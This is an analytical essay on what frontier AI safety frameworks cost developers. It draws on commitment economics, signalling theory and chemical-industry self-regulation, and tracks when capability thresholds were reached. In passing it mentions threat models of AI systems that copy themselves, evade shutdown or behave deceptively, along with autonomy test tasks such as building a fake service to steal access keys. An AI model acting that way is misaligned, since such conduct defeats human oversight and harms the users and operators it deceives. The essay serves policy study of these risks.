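# How much frontier AI safety frameworks cost the developers that adopted them

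## What frontier safety frameworks promise and what "cheap" means

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which a company that trains the most capable AI models sets out how it will keep them from causing a catastrophe. In most frameworks, the company lists dangerous abilities that a future model might have, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon, and promises stronger protection, or a halt, if a model turns out to have one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023, and eleven other developers had followed by March 2025.

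Critics often say that frontier safety frameworks cost developers almost nothing. The dangerous abilities were beyond the models of the day, the wording left room for judgement, some duties depended on what competitors did, and each developer could rewrite its own framework. Whether the critics are right depends largely on which cost they mean. Following a single promise helps show when a developer would have to spend money.

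### One promise, step by step

Frontier safety frameworks make conditional promises. Holden Karnofsky worked on the idea with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and described the general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024): if a model has capability X, the developer must have protective measures Y in place, and will delay the model if it needs time to implement them.

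Anthropic (2023) built Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) from conditionals of this kind. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms, and its promise about ASL-3 was the one that had consequences. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was at ASL-2, which meant that it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but not reliably enough to matter in practice.

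A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would "substantially increase" the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with what that person could manage with search engines and textbooks. By a catastrophe Anthropic meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The ability counts even if a thief would first have to bring it out with extra training, so long as that training costs less than 1% of the original bill. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore does not keep it below the line, because a thief could cheaply undo the teaching. (A model could also reach ASL-3 by a separate route, through early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.)

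Anthropic promised to test for warning signs each time a model's "effective compute" grew fourfold, and every three months regardless. Effective compute is roughly the amount of computation a model would have needed if training methods had never improved. Anthropic also aimed for the tests to trigger early, leaving a safety margin of sixfold growth in effective compute before the real danger. If a model falls just short of the trigger at one test, the next test comes after at most fourfold growth, so on paper it should catch the model with a factor of 1.5 to spare. But in September 2023 Anthropic was still developing its bioweapons tests, and it conceded that such evaluations were "fundamentally difficult".

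Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to secure its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with a copy run it. Security had to be strong enough that terrorists and criminal hackers were unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights and a hostile state could not do so without significant expense. Before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff, world-class experts had to spend at least many dozens of hours per subject trying to get serious help with a catastrophic attack from it, and fail. Automatic misuse detection also had to be running by then.

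If the safeguards are missing, training stops and Anthropic checks whether the test was oversensitive. If it was, Anthropic may write a better test, amend the policy and resume training. If the model is close to the threshold, training stays stopped until the security measures exist. If the model has already crossed it, Anthropic locks down the weights and senior executives consider whether to delete them. Customers would keep access to older models during a pause. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, so it evidently thought that keeping its commitment might cost it money.

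### Who has published a framework

OpenAI (2023) followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, under which it would deploy only models rated "medium" or below after safeguards, and develop further only those rated "high" or below. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. That May, sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which obliged each to publish a framework by the next summit, in France. Four more signed later. In March 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The number was still twelve in December 2025. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had still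 published nothing, while IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung had covered AI that runs on its devices.

The twelve frameworks promise different things. In the December 2025 edition of its comparison, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight. Cohere's framework had neither. Google DeepMind's first version provided for a halt but, as the Carnegie Endowment noted, let the company choose the safeguards for each threshold case by case. A developer that has not promised to halt cannot incur the cost of halting by keeping its commitments, so any general statement about what the frameworks cost averages over quite different commitments.

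### Three costs

The cost of adopting a framework covers the work a developer must do however capable its models become, such as drafting the text, running the tests and writing the reports. Version 1.0 of the RSP also called for a designated officer who would report to the board every quarter. This work requires salaries and computing time but does not change the products. Anthropic said in 2023 that, beyond practices it already followed, the commitments did "not alter current uses of Claude".

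Keeping a framework's promises, by contrast, requires the developer to pay for safeguards. The developer may also lose revenue, since a model that waits for its safeguards earns nothing while a rival's model is on sale. Some of the spending comes well before a model reaches any threshold, when the promise can look inactive to outsiders. Carnegie Endowment quotes a statement by Anthropic that its security, trust and safety, red-teaming (attacking the company's own models) and interpretability (studying the models' inner workings) teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting the ASL-3 standard in time.

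Not all of that money is a cost of the framework, though. A developer would guard its weights anyway, because they are among the most valuable things it owns. Anthropic already treated them as core intellectual property, and it acknowledged that its ASL-2 deployment measures overlapped substantially with what it had promised the White House two months earlier. A framework's cost is the *extra* spending it causes, which outsiders can rarely see and quite possibly the developers can't either.

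A developer that breaks a promise can lose reputation, staff and customers, and can face penalties where a law provides for them. It can also break a promise without openly defying it, by revising the promise first and then complying with the revised version. Under Version 1.0 of Anthropic's framework, the company's board had to approve any revision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that helps to choose the company's directors), and Anthropic had to publish the change before acting on it. No regulator, customer or competitor had to agree. Anthropic (2026) describes the February 2026 version as "a comprehensive rewrite".

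The cost of breaking limits how much the cost of keeping can matter. Suppose that holding back a model for two months would lose a developer $500 million, and that breaking its promise would lose it $50 million in customers and staff. If the developer looks only to its own money, it breaks the promise. The promise then put $50 million at stake and never the $500 million, however strict the wording. Swap the two figures and the same wording binds. (On the day of signing, the developer would also discount both sums by the chance that the threshold is never reached.)

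A framework can be cheap to adopt but expensive to keep. If it is also expensive to break, it resembles a loan guarantee, where the guarantor pays nothing at signing but may later owe the whole sum, and a court can enforce the debt. If it is cheap to break, the developer is likely to abandon it in the very situation it was written for. Both kinds of framework are "nearly costless" to adopt, so the phrase is of little use unless the writer specifies which cost it refers to.

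### Cheap talk, costly promise or flexible design

Sceptics regard the frameworks as cheap talk, the game theorists' term for statements that cost nothing to make and bind nobody. Their argument rests on competition and on the texts themselves. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that rivals can undercut a developer that spends on safety, so voluntary commitments come under steady pressure to erode. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks and found commitments so vague that an outsider could hardly determine whether a developer had kept them. A company that copied every leading practice from its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median. Five large developers issued fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these had "weak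 teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

Others hold that the promises were real and became expensive. In Version 1.0, Anthropic expected its ASL-3 commitments to be "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two. *Scaling AI Safely*, an early Federation of American Scientists review of the Anthropic and OpenAI policies, calls the pause promises "costly signals" of seriousness. That label seems premature, because a promise to pause costs nothing until a pause falls due, and until then it signals seriousness only to the extent that breaking it would hurt the developer. The same review gives another reason for doubt, which is that developers have an incentive to exploit ambiguous phrases like "substantial increase" because safeguards are costly. The case that the promises became expensive has to rest on what developers did once their models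 reached the thresholds.

The frameworks' designers would reject part of this criticism, because they meant the commitments to require little of developers at signing. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) recommended such policies both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry. Both groups could support them because the policies would become burdensome only if dangerous capabilities appeared. Carnegie Endowment acknowledges that someone who thinks the dangerous capability is far off might expect the commitment to amount to "little beyond running evaluations". The designers also did not expect voluntary promises to restrain developers for long. METR called them a first step and no substitute for regulation, and Karnofsky did not expect them to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

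This defence would be untestable if every revision could pass as learning, but METR attached conditions against which revisions can be checked. Developers were not to change their policies in a rushed or opaque way. A developer that carried on because its rivals would not stop was to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. METR also wanted adoption to be "a strong and reliable signal" of how a developer would behave in the face of danger, which is hard to reconcile with a document that the developer can easily loosen.

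The sceptics and the designers largely agree that signing was cheap, but they disagree about whether developers have used the flexibility as the designers intended. The sceptics also disagree with those who think the promises became expensive. That dispute is more a matter of fact, and how developers act when their models reach the thresholds could in principle settle it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

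A theoretical model can estimate the cost a self-interested developer should expect when it signs, given the probability of reaching the threshold and the penalty for backing out. The estimate is only as reliable as those two inputs, and it isn't evidence of what the people who signed were thinking.

A framework's text sets the limit of what the developer has committed to do. If the text never requires a halt, the framework is cheap in that respect, and no further evidence is needed. A strict text is much weaker evidence that a framework is costly, because the developer may interpret it loosely when the time comes, or replace it. Version histories help because they show when clauses changed. A developer that loosens a clause shortly before it would have applied has probably saved itself something, but it may also have learned that the clause relied on a bad test. The date alone doesn't distinguish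 between these explanations.

How developers acted at the thresholds is the closest we have to direct evidence of what keeping their promises cost, but most of the record consists of their own accounts, and it remains unclear what they would have done anyway. An earlier round of promises shows the difficulty. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on eight commitments from 2023 and found that early signatories tended to score higher. The scores don't show whether signing changed how those companies behaved or careful companies signed early, and they don't measure what compliance cost.

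A statute can put a figure on the cost of breaking a framework, but that figure is usually a maximum. Until a regulator has collected a penalty, the likely cost is a guess.

The sums that developers have paid or risked over copyright, product liability and bias are a benchmark for the cost of the frameworks, not part of it. They show what AI companies pay when outsiders can sue over harm that has already happened. If those sums are far larger than anything a framework has cost, the frameworks were cheap by comparison. Part of the gap would not reflect badly on developers, since the catastrophes that the frameworks address have not occurred and nobody can sue over them.

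## Why a promise about a distant event costs little to make

Economists have studied promises like those in the frameworks since the 1970s, mostly with governments and job applicants in mind. Their work helps explain why such promises are easy to make and why outsiders may have good reason to doubt them.

### Why the promise looks different when it falls due

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build houses there, so it says it won't pay for dams and levees. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the better choice, so the government pays. People who foresee this build on the plain anyway. Economists call this time inconsistency, where the best plan to announce is no longer the best plan to carry out, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

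The patent example is closer to a safety framework. A government promises patents to encourage invention. Once an invention exists, the promise has already had that effect, and the public would be better off if everyone could copy the invention freely. A government that decided each case afresh would therefore refuse the patent.

A developer is in a similar position. Before its models are dangerous, it benefits if people expect it to pause later. Regulators may hold off, and cautious researchers may be more willing to work there. By the time a model reaches the threshold, the developer has already had many of these benefits, and most of what remains is the cost of the pause. This can happen even if the developer was sincere when it signed, because whoever decides later has no reason to care how expectations of that decision affected people earlier. Kydland and Prescott stress that shortsightedness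 isn't the cause, since their policymaker takes the whole future into account.

The freedom to revise can therefore hurt the party that has it. In Kydland and Prescott's model of inflation, a government that picks the best policy at each moment ends up with higher inflation than one that must keep prices stable, and no lower unemployment, because the public expects the inflation. A developer might likewise earn more trust by making a promise it could not take back.

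Such a promise could still be flexible. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* points out that a rule can prescribe different responses to different circumstances, as long as it fixes them in advance. An if-then commitment has this form. The developer's power to rewrite the rule after the circumstances have arisen undermines the commitment.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the LessWrong forum, imagines a commitment made in 2020 to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since done this, or nearly done it, and the post argues that companies should therefore pause. The example is weak evidence about real promises, because nobody made this one and conditions are easy to pick in hindsight. But it illustrates how a condition that sounded alarming in advance can seem ordinary once it is met.

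### What outsiders can learn from a framework

Governments and prospective employees want to know which developers would really pause, but a developer can say it would pause whether or not that is true. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an informed party can convey when its interests differ from the listener's. They found that it can credibly indicate only a range, rather than exactly what it knows. Under certain assumptions, the listener does better the closer the two parties' interests are.

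Suppose a government is choosing how closely to supervise a developer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The right level depends on how readily the developer would abandon its promises, which only the developer knows, and every level is equally likely to be right. The developer always wants 0.1 less supervision than is right. If the government believed exact reports of the right level, every developer would understate it by 0.1.

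Developers can credibly send at most two different messages. Those whose right level of supervision is below 0.7 ask for light supervision and get 0.35, the average for their range. The rest accept strict supervision and get 0.85. A developer at exactly 0.7 wants 0.6, which is equally far from 0.35 and 0.85, so it has no reason to prefer either message. A developer that needs supervision of 0.6 therefore sends the same message as one that needs none. If developers want 0.25 less supervision than is right, the government learns nothing from what they say.

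Outsiders can verify part of a framework, such as whether the developer has published the reports it promised. But they most need to know whether the developer would give up months of revenue to honor the framework, and they cannot check that in advance.

Spending money is not enough by itself to prove a developer's sincerity. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows why with an example in which employers cannot tell workers worth 1 from workers worth 2, but can see how much education each has. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. The more productive workers get the education because it leaves them with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would earn without it. The less productive workers don't, because it would leave them with only 2 − 1.5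 = 0.5. Education then identifies the more productive workers, although in the example it does not raise their productivity. If it cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

Writing a framework and running the tests probably costs careful and careless developers about the same, so outsiders can learn little from adoption alone about which kind a developer is. They could learn more from a promise to pause. The promise adds little to a careful developer's costs, because it would have paused anyway, but a careless developer would give up revenue it meant to take. However, if the careless developer can break the promise with little penalty, it will sign too.

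### A rough estimate of the cost at signing

A simple formula brings these ideas together. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published model:

Expected cost at signing = A + p × d × E[min(C, R)]

Here A is the cost of adopting the framework, p is the chance that a model reaches the threshold, and d is what a dollar at that date is worth today. C is the cost of keeping the promise and R is the cost of breaking it. A self-interested developer pays the smaller of the two, min(C, R). E denotes the average over the values that C and R might take.

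Suppose that p is 0.5, d is 0.8 (roughly a two-year wait at 12% a year), and C is equally likely to be $0.2bn, for a short delay while the developer finishes its safeguards, or $2bn, for a long halt. If the developer cannot break its promise, it pays $1.1bn on average when the threshold arrives. Multiplying by p and d gives an expected cost of $0.44bn at signing, excluding A. The table compares this with cases where the developer can break its promise, and with a more distant threshold where p is 0.1 and d is 0.5 (about six years at the same rate).

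| Cost of breaking (R) | What the developer does at the threshold | Cost at signing, nearer threshold | Cost at signing, distant threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking is impossible | Always keeps the promise | $0.44bn | $0.055bn |
| $0.5bn | Keeps it if C is $0.2bn, breaks it if C is $2bn | $0.14bn | $0.0175bn |
| $0.05bn | Always breaks it | $0.02bn | $0.0025bn |

A developer can reduce p and d by setting its thresholds far above its present models. In September 2024, the Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments judged that even the most powerful models were not yet capable enough to pose the catastrophic risks in question. Escape clauses reduce R because they make it harder for outsiders to point to a broken promise. Revisions that few people notice also reduce R. The cost at signing in the table's most expensive case is 176 times the cost in its cheapest, although the safeguards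 and the halt would cost the same in both.

In the middle row, where R is $0.5bn, the developer keeps its promise if the delay is short and breaks it if the halt would be long, which may well be when the danger is hardest to fix. Of the $0.14bn expected cost, $0.04bn comes from keeping the promise and $0.10bn from breaking it, which does nothing to improve safety. A promise can therefore have a substantial expected cost for the developer and still be broken in the worst case.

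Economic theory cannot supply the values of p, C and R. The value of p depends on technical progress and on how the developer writes its thresholds and runs its tests. C depends partly on what rivals do during a pause. R is probably the hardest to estimate, because even the developer may not know how customers and staff would react to a broken promise until it has broken one. Legal penalties could also raise R later.

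R may be low where outsiders blame a whole industry for one company's conduct. Lenox (2004) observed in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the industry as a whole often bears the costs of a failure to self-regulate. A self-interested developer counts only its own share of that damage.

### The case for making the promise anyway

Defenders of conditional promises can accept this arithmetic and still argue that developers will make a promise that costs little today. They can add that developers are more likely to make it while the threshold is distant and nobody knows who will reach it first.

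Their best argument, I think, would have to be about preparation, because preparation changes C.

Suppose early work on safeguards would cut the cost of the long halt from $2bn to $0.4bn. With R at $0.5bn, the developer would then keep its promise in both cases, and the expected cost at signing would fall from $0.14bn to $0.12bn, excluding the cost of the early work. The promise would be cheaper and more reliable, so a low cost doesn't prove that a promise is empty.

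On the nearer threshold's figures, early work saves the developer an expected $0.32bn if it cannot break the promise, $0.02bn if R is $0.5bn, and nothing if R is $0.05bn. A purely self-interested developer would spend no more than that on the work, so the argument from preparation also depends on R. Defenders can reply that companies don't make every decision this way. A published standard may make it easier for a security team to win a budget, whatever the finance department thinks the promise is worth.

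A published promise also gives rivals something to match. Even if it costs nothing to make, it can help developers coordinate when each is willing to wait as long as the others do, because none of them gains by misleading the rest. It helps much less when each would rather go ahead while the others wait.

Legislators can also use the text of a voluntary framework. Transformer, an AI policy publication, described a blueprint proposed by a group of researchers that would match specific model capabilities and harms to policy responses, and noted that it closely resembled if-then commitments. A legislature that borrows from a voluntary framework can add the penalties it lacked. The framework might then prove useful even if no developer would have followed it without them.

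Finally, developers have reputations to protect. Spence modelled job applicants, who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. He noted that for more prominent parties, such a reputation can serve the same purpose as applicants' costly signals. Frontier developers are few and well known, and they deal with the same governments and the same pool of researchers year after year. Their R is therefore unlikely to be zero even where no law applies, though we can't tell from this whether it is closer to $0.05bn or $5bn.

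### What happened in the chemical industry

Other industries have made voluntary promises for long enough that the results can be studied. The US chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

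King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested two opposing theories of self-regulation programmes. On the hopeful theory, members improve without formal penalties because they shame laggards, absorb new norms and copy each other's best practices. They may also raise the standard for companies outside the programme. On the pessimistic theory, membership makes poor performers look like good ones, which lets them relax their efforts.

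King and Lenox used emissions reports that 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, filed with the US Environmental Protection Agency between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how quickly each firm improved relative to that norm. Firms that were dirtier than their sectors were more likely to be members, and in the main regressions members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that the programme had probably not sped up its members' improvement, and were more cautious about whether it had slowed that improvement.

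Some evidence also supported the hopeful theory. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and after 1990 non-members began to improve faster while members kept improving at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed outside pressure at the firms that had not joined.

One weakness of the study is that firms chose whether to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger pointed out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that firms that found it hard to cut pollution might have joined to get help, which would make the programme look worse than it was. To correct for this, they looked for influences on membership that had no direct effect on the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might lead the company to join, but would not by itself clean up its plant in Louisiana. In the journal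 version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution at the average plant was falling by about 4% a year, so this equals roughly four years of lost progress.

Yet the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* that membership in the programme prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a fall of only 0.66 per 100 plants. The contrast with pollution may arise because an accident damages the firm that has it, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people.

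The accident result matters for AI because frameworks also aim to prevent rare disasters, but the comparison is loose. Responsible Care members had obligations every year, and chemical firms could learn from past accidents. The most expensive promise in a framework may require nothing for years and then impose its full cost at once. Neither the pollution studies nor the accident study tested a promise of that kind.

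Members could also gain from the programme without cutting their emissions faster. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one chemical firm's accident harmed other firms more after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had formed a self-regulatory institution. That gives companies a reason to set up a voluntary programme even if they intend to do little under it.

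Nuclear power is a more encouraging precedent. King and Lenox cite research that credits the US industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members than Responsible Care, and regulation had dampened competition among them. It could also call on the government's nuclear regulator, and twice gave the regulator its own assessments, which led to a shutdown order in one case. The Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a later summary of the research, also attributes success to impartial checks on compliance, combined with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, but they compete hard.

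## How far above existing models the thresholds were set

The sceptics are right that developers set their thresholds above the models they had, and developers mostly said so. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced its framework in May 2024, it described the risks as "beyond the reach of present-day models". Meta (2025) wrote in February 2025 that the catastrophic outcomes it listed "do not reflect current capabilities of our models".

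Anthropic was less sure in September 2023. Tests for biological and autonomous abilities had put a model similar to Claude 2 "strictly below ASL-3". But Anthropic didn't know how much bigger a model would have to be before it posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and saw "a real risk that the next generation of models could qualify".

The framework OpenAI published in December 2023 did not show how the company's models compared with its thresholds. OpenAI promised a regularly updated scorecard rating its models from Low to Critical in four areas, but the framework contained only a template with invented ratings, and OpenAI called its estimates of where the levels lay "speculative". In May 2024, OpenAI (2024) repeated its promise to release only models rated Medium or below after safeguards. This implies that its products, including the new GPT-4o, were at Medium or below with safeguards,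 but does not show what they could do without them. OpenAI's rewritten *Preparedness Framework* (2025), released in April, reported that even the company's most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity.

### Where each developer drew the line

OpenAI, Google and Meta set roughly the same threshold for biology. OpenAI's High level covered a model that could help "anyone with basic training in a relevant field", such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, create a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threat. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* set its threshold at a model that could significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats. One of Meta's scenarios involved small groups with low or moderate skill carrying out complex laboratory work. Anthropic defined ASL-3 more broadly. It did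 not specify the attacker's training and it included new methods of attack, though it expected the extra risk to come first from non-state attackers.

A model that only made experts more capable could stay below a threshold defined by help to amateurs. OpenAI rated help for existing experts with known threats as Medium, and it allowed itself to sell models with that rating.

Three of the four developers set a threshold at helping amateurs make known weapons. This is some evidence that they put the line where they thought serious danger began, because a developer that wanted a threshold it would never meet could have chosen a much higher one, such as a model that runs a weapons programme unaided. It isn't strong evidence, because the companies read one another's work and may not have chosen their thresholds independently. Google cites the Anthropic and OpenAI policies in its document and thanks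 METR for its advice.

Meta's Critical level was harder to reach than its scenarios suggest. A model qualified only if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario, which Meta defined as meaning the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* objected that the meaning of "uniquely" was unclear. On one reading, whenever a rival released an equally dangerous model, Meta's model would have to be more dangerous to qualify. Anthropic had guarded against this in 2023. It allowed that a model might drop back below ASL-3 if dangerous information became more widely available, but it did not count information made available by other companies' language models.

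The cybersecurity thresholds were much further apart. A model reached one of Google's two thresholds if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. To reach OpenAI's High level, a model had to succeed against hardened targets, either by finding valuable weaknesses and showing how to exploit them without human help, or by carrying out a whole operation from a detailed plan. To reach Critical in the 2023 version, it had to produce working attacks on previously unknown flaws "across all software projects", or devise and execute a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

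Most of these definitions depend on words like "substantially", "meaningfully" and "significantly", so they can't be used to measure how far a given model is from a threshold. Meta conceded that the science of evaluation could not yet supply definitive numbers, but Anthropic gave some for autonomy. It listed five sample tasks, each of which would take a competent human specialist roughly two to eight hours. They included writing a simple self-spreading program and building a fake copy of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and it met the threshold if it passed half the tasks. The tasks were placeholders, though, and Anthropic said they would "almost certainly change substantially".

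### How long the thresholds took to arrive

We can't tell from the wording how far away a threshold was, so the best available measure is how long a developer took to first apply the matching safeguards. Anthropic was the first to do so, in May 2025 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). OpenAI applied its High safeguards in biology two months later and reached Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The table counts calendar months.

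| Threshold | First published | First applied | Lag (months) | Months since OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic ASL-3 | September 2023 | May 2025 (Claude Opus 4) | 20 | – |
| OpenAI High, biology | December 2023 | July 2025 (ChatGPT agent) | 19 | 3 |
| OpenAI High, cybersecurity | December 2023 | February 2026 (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 26 | 10 |
| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | December 2023 | September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) | 33 | 17 |
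| Meta High, chemistry and biology | February 2025 | April 2026 (Muse Spark) | 14 | – |
| Meta High, cybersecurity | February 2025 | July 2026 (Muse Spark 1.1) | 17 | – |

On most of these dates, the developer had not shown that its model crossed the threshold. In *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed the new safeguards and might remove them if it did not. OpenAI's two High ratings were also precautionary. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* assessed the model as "likely reaching" high risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards, because Meta's tests could not rule out a material contribution to an attack. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta could not rule out high risk in cybersecurity either. In these cases the lag may understate how far away the threshold was. Astra is the exception. On 7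 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, and after further tests it concluded that the model had.

The 33-month figure has a different problem, because OpenAI redefined its levels in April 2025. It changed one route to Critical from breaking into all software projects to breaking into "many hardened real-world critical systems", and its description of Astra closely follows the newer wording. The other route, the novel attack from a broad goal, didn't change, so Astra may have met the 2023 definition that way. If it didn't, the original threshold was still unmet after 33 months. Meta's lags also span two documents, because Meta had replaced its 2025 framework by the time it assessed Muse Spark.

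Even with these corrections, the thresholds were close to existing models by the standards of most regulation. The lags in the table range from a little over a year to under three years.

### Why distance alone proves little

A threshold meant as a warning has to be set above the capabilities of current models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes thresholds in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) as predefined notions of risk that indicate when a developer should do more. If Anthropic had set the ASL-3 threshold low enough for Claude 2 to reach it, the company would have had to withdraw the model or fix it immediately. That might have been a good rule, but it would have left no time to prepare.

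Safeguards can take a long time to prepare. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that many safeguards for High and Critical models, such as stronger security, need "adequate lead time". Anthropic guessed that protecting the weights of an ASL-4 model would probably require new security research and "multiple years of advance planning". If that guess is right, a threshold 20 or 30 months away could be too close, because the developer might reach it before its safeguards were ready.

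A threshold set far above existing models supports the sceptics' charge in two situations. In the first, the developer never expected to reach the threshold, or expected to reach it so late that the cost hardly mattered. In the second, the developer had not decided what it would do once a model reached the threshold, so it could choose an inexpensive response.

### Whether developers expected to arrive

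Anthropic came closest to publishing a forecast. It estimated that ASL-3 was a year or two away, which was about right, since it first applied the safeguards 20 months later. It was too pessimistic about the next generation of models, because every model before Claude Opus 4 stayed at ASL-2. Having published that estimate, Anthropic can hardly say it thought the threshold was remote.

The other developers were vaguer. Google aimed to implement its framework by early 2025, which it expected to be "well before these risks materialize". This suggests that Google thought no threshold was imminent, but it could have expected the first in 2026 or in 2040. It left forecasting when models would reach its thresholds to future work. Meta noted that experts disagreed considerably about how AI would develop and when particular abilities might emerge. OpenAI promised in 2023 to forecast risks but gave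 no dates. In April 2025, when it published the second version of its framework, it described itself as "on the cusp" of systems that could do new science, and said that such systems would soon be able to create meaningful risks of severe harm. It applied its High safeguards in biology three months later, so at least one threshold was close when the second version came out.

These timescales reduce the expected cost of a promise but still leave a substantial part of it. At the 12% annual discount rate used in the earlier example, a cost 20 months away counts for 83% of its face value today, and a cost 33 months away for 73%. A start-up that is unsure of surviving might discount future costs much more steeply, but even at 50% a year, the figures are 51% and 33%.

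The probability of reaching the threshold has more effect. At 12% a year, a developer that gave itself a 50% chance of reaching ASL-3 in 20 months would count about 41% of the eventual cost when it signed. With a 5% chance it would count about 4%. "Nearly costless" is a fair description of the second case and a poor one of the first, before allowing for the developer's freedom to break the promise. (A fast-growing company should also expect a delay to cost it more in later years, when it has more revenue to lose.)

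No developer published the probability it had in mind. Anthropic planned to forecast each model's abilities before training it, including the chance that it would reach the next safety level, but the forecasts were for its executives and board. The phrase "real risk" is too vague to convert into a number. Judging by the companies' statements, the claim that thresholds were too remote to burden developers is weakest for Anthropic's ASL-3 and for OpenAI's High level after April 2025. It is more plausible for the most advanced abilities, such as fully automating AI research at a fraction of human labour costs, which Google's framework includes.

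### What was supposed to happen on arrival

Anthropic described its response at ASL-3 in some detail, including how many hours outside experts would spend trying to misuse the model. It committed to defining ASL-4, and the tests for it, before training any model beyond the point where the ASL-3 tests triggered, and to defining ASL-5 before training ASL-4 models. Until then it offered only an "early guess". An ASL-4 model might be the main source of national security risk in a major area, or might be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it. The safeguards might include better security than the strongest technology companies have, outside audits, and an "affirmative case" that the model would not deliberately undermine them. Anthropic warned that the final version would probably differ greatly from its guesses about higher levels.

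Anthropic argued that it couldn't yet define ASL-4 fully. Biosafety levels refer to pathogens that already exist, whereas ASL-4 referred to systems nobody had built, and definitions written in 2023 "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". The argument is reasonable, and tying the new definition to the arrival of ASL-3 at least gave Anthropic a deadline. But Anthropic also estimated that ASL-4 security would take years to plan, so a company that waits until ASL-3 to settle the requirements may leave itself too little time. Anthropic published a sketch of ASL-4 so that preparations could begin early, but the sketch didn't oblige anyone to budget for the work.

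In 2023, OpenAI promised that if a model reached Critical risk, it would put in place "sufficient mitigations" to bring the risk back to High before developing the model further, but it did not say which measures would be sufficient. It also required dependable evidence that the model would not start Critical-level tasks on its own. The April 2025 version of its framework required OpenAI to halt further development "until we have specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard.

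On paper, that is the strictest response in any of the four frameworks, because a developer with no standard must stop, but its cost depends on how long OpenAI takes to write one. The halt would last years if the standard requires years of research, but it may be very short if OpenAI decides that measures it could install this month are enough. OpenAI would also be writing the standard with a valuable model waiting, which is when economic theory predicts the most pressure to be lenient.

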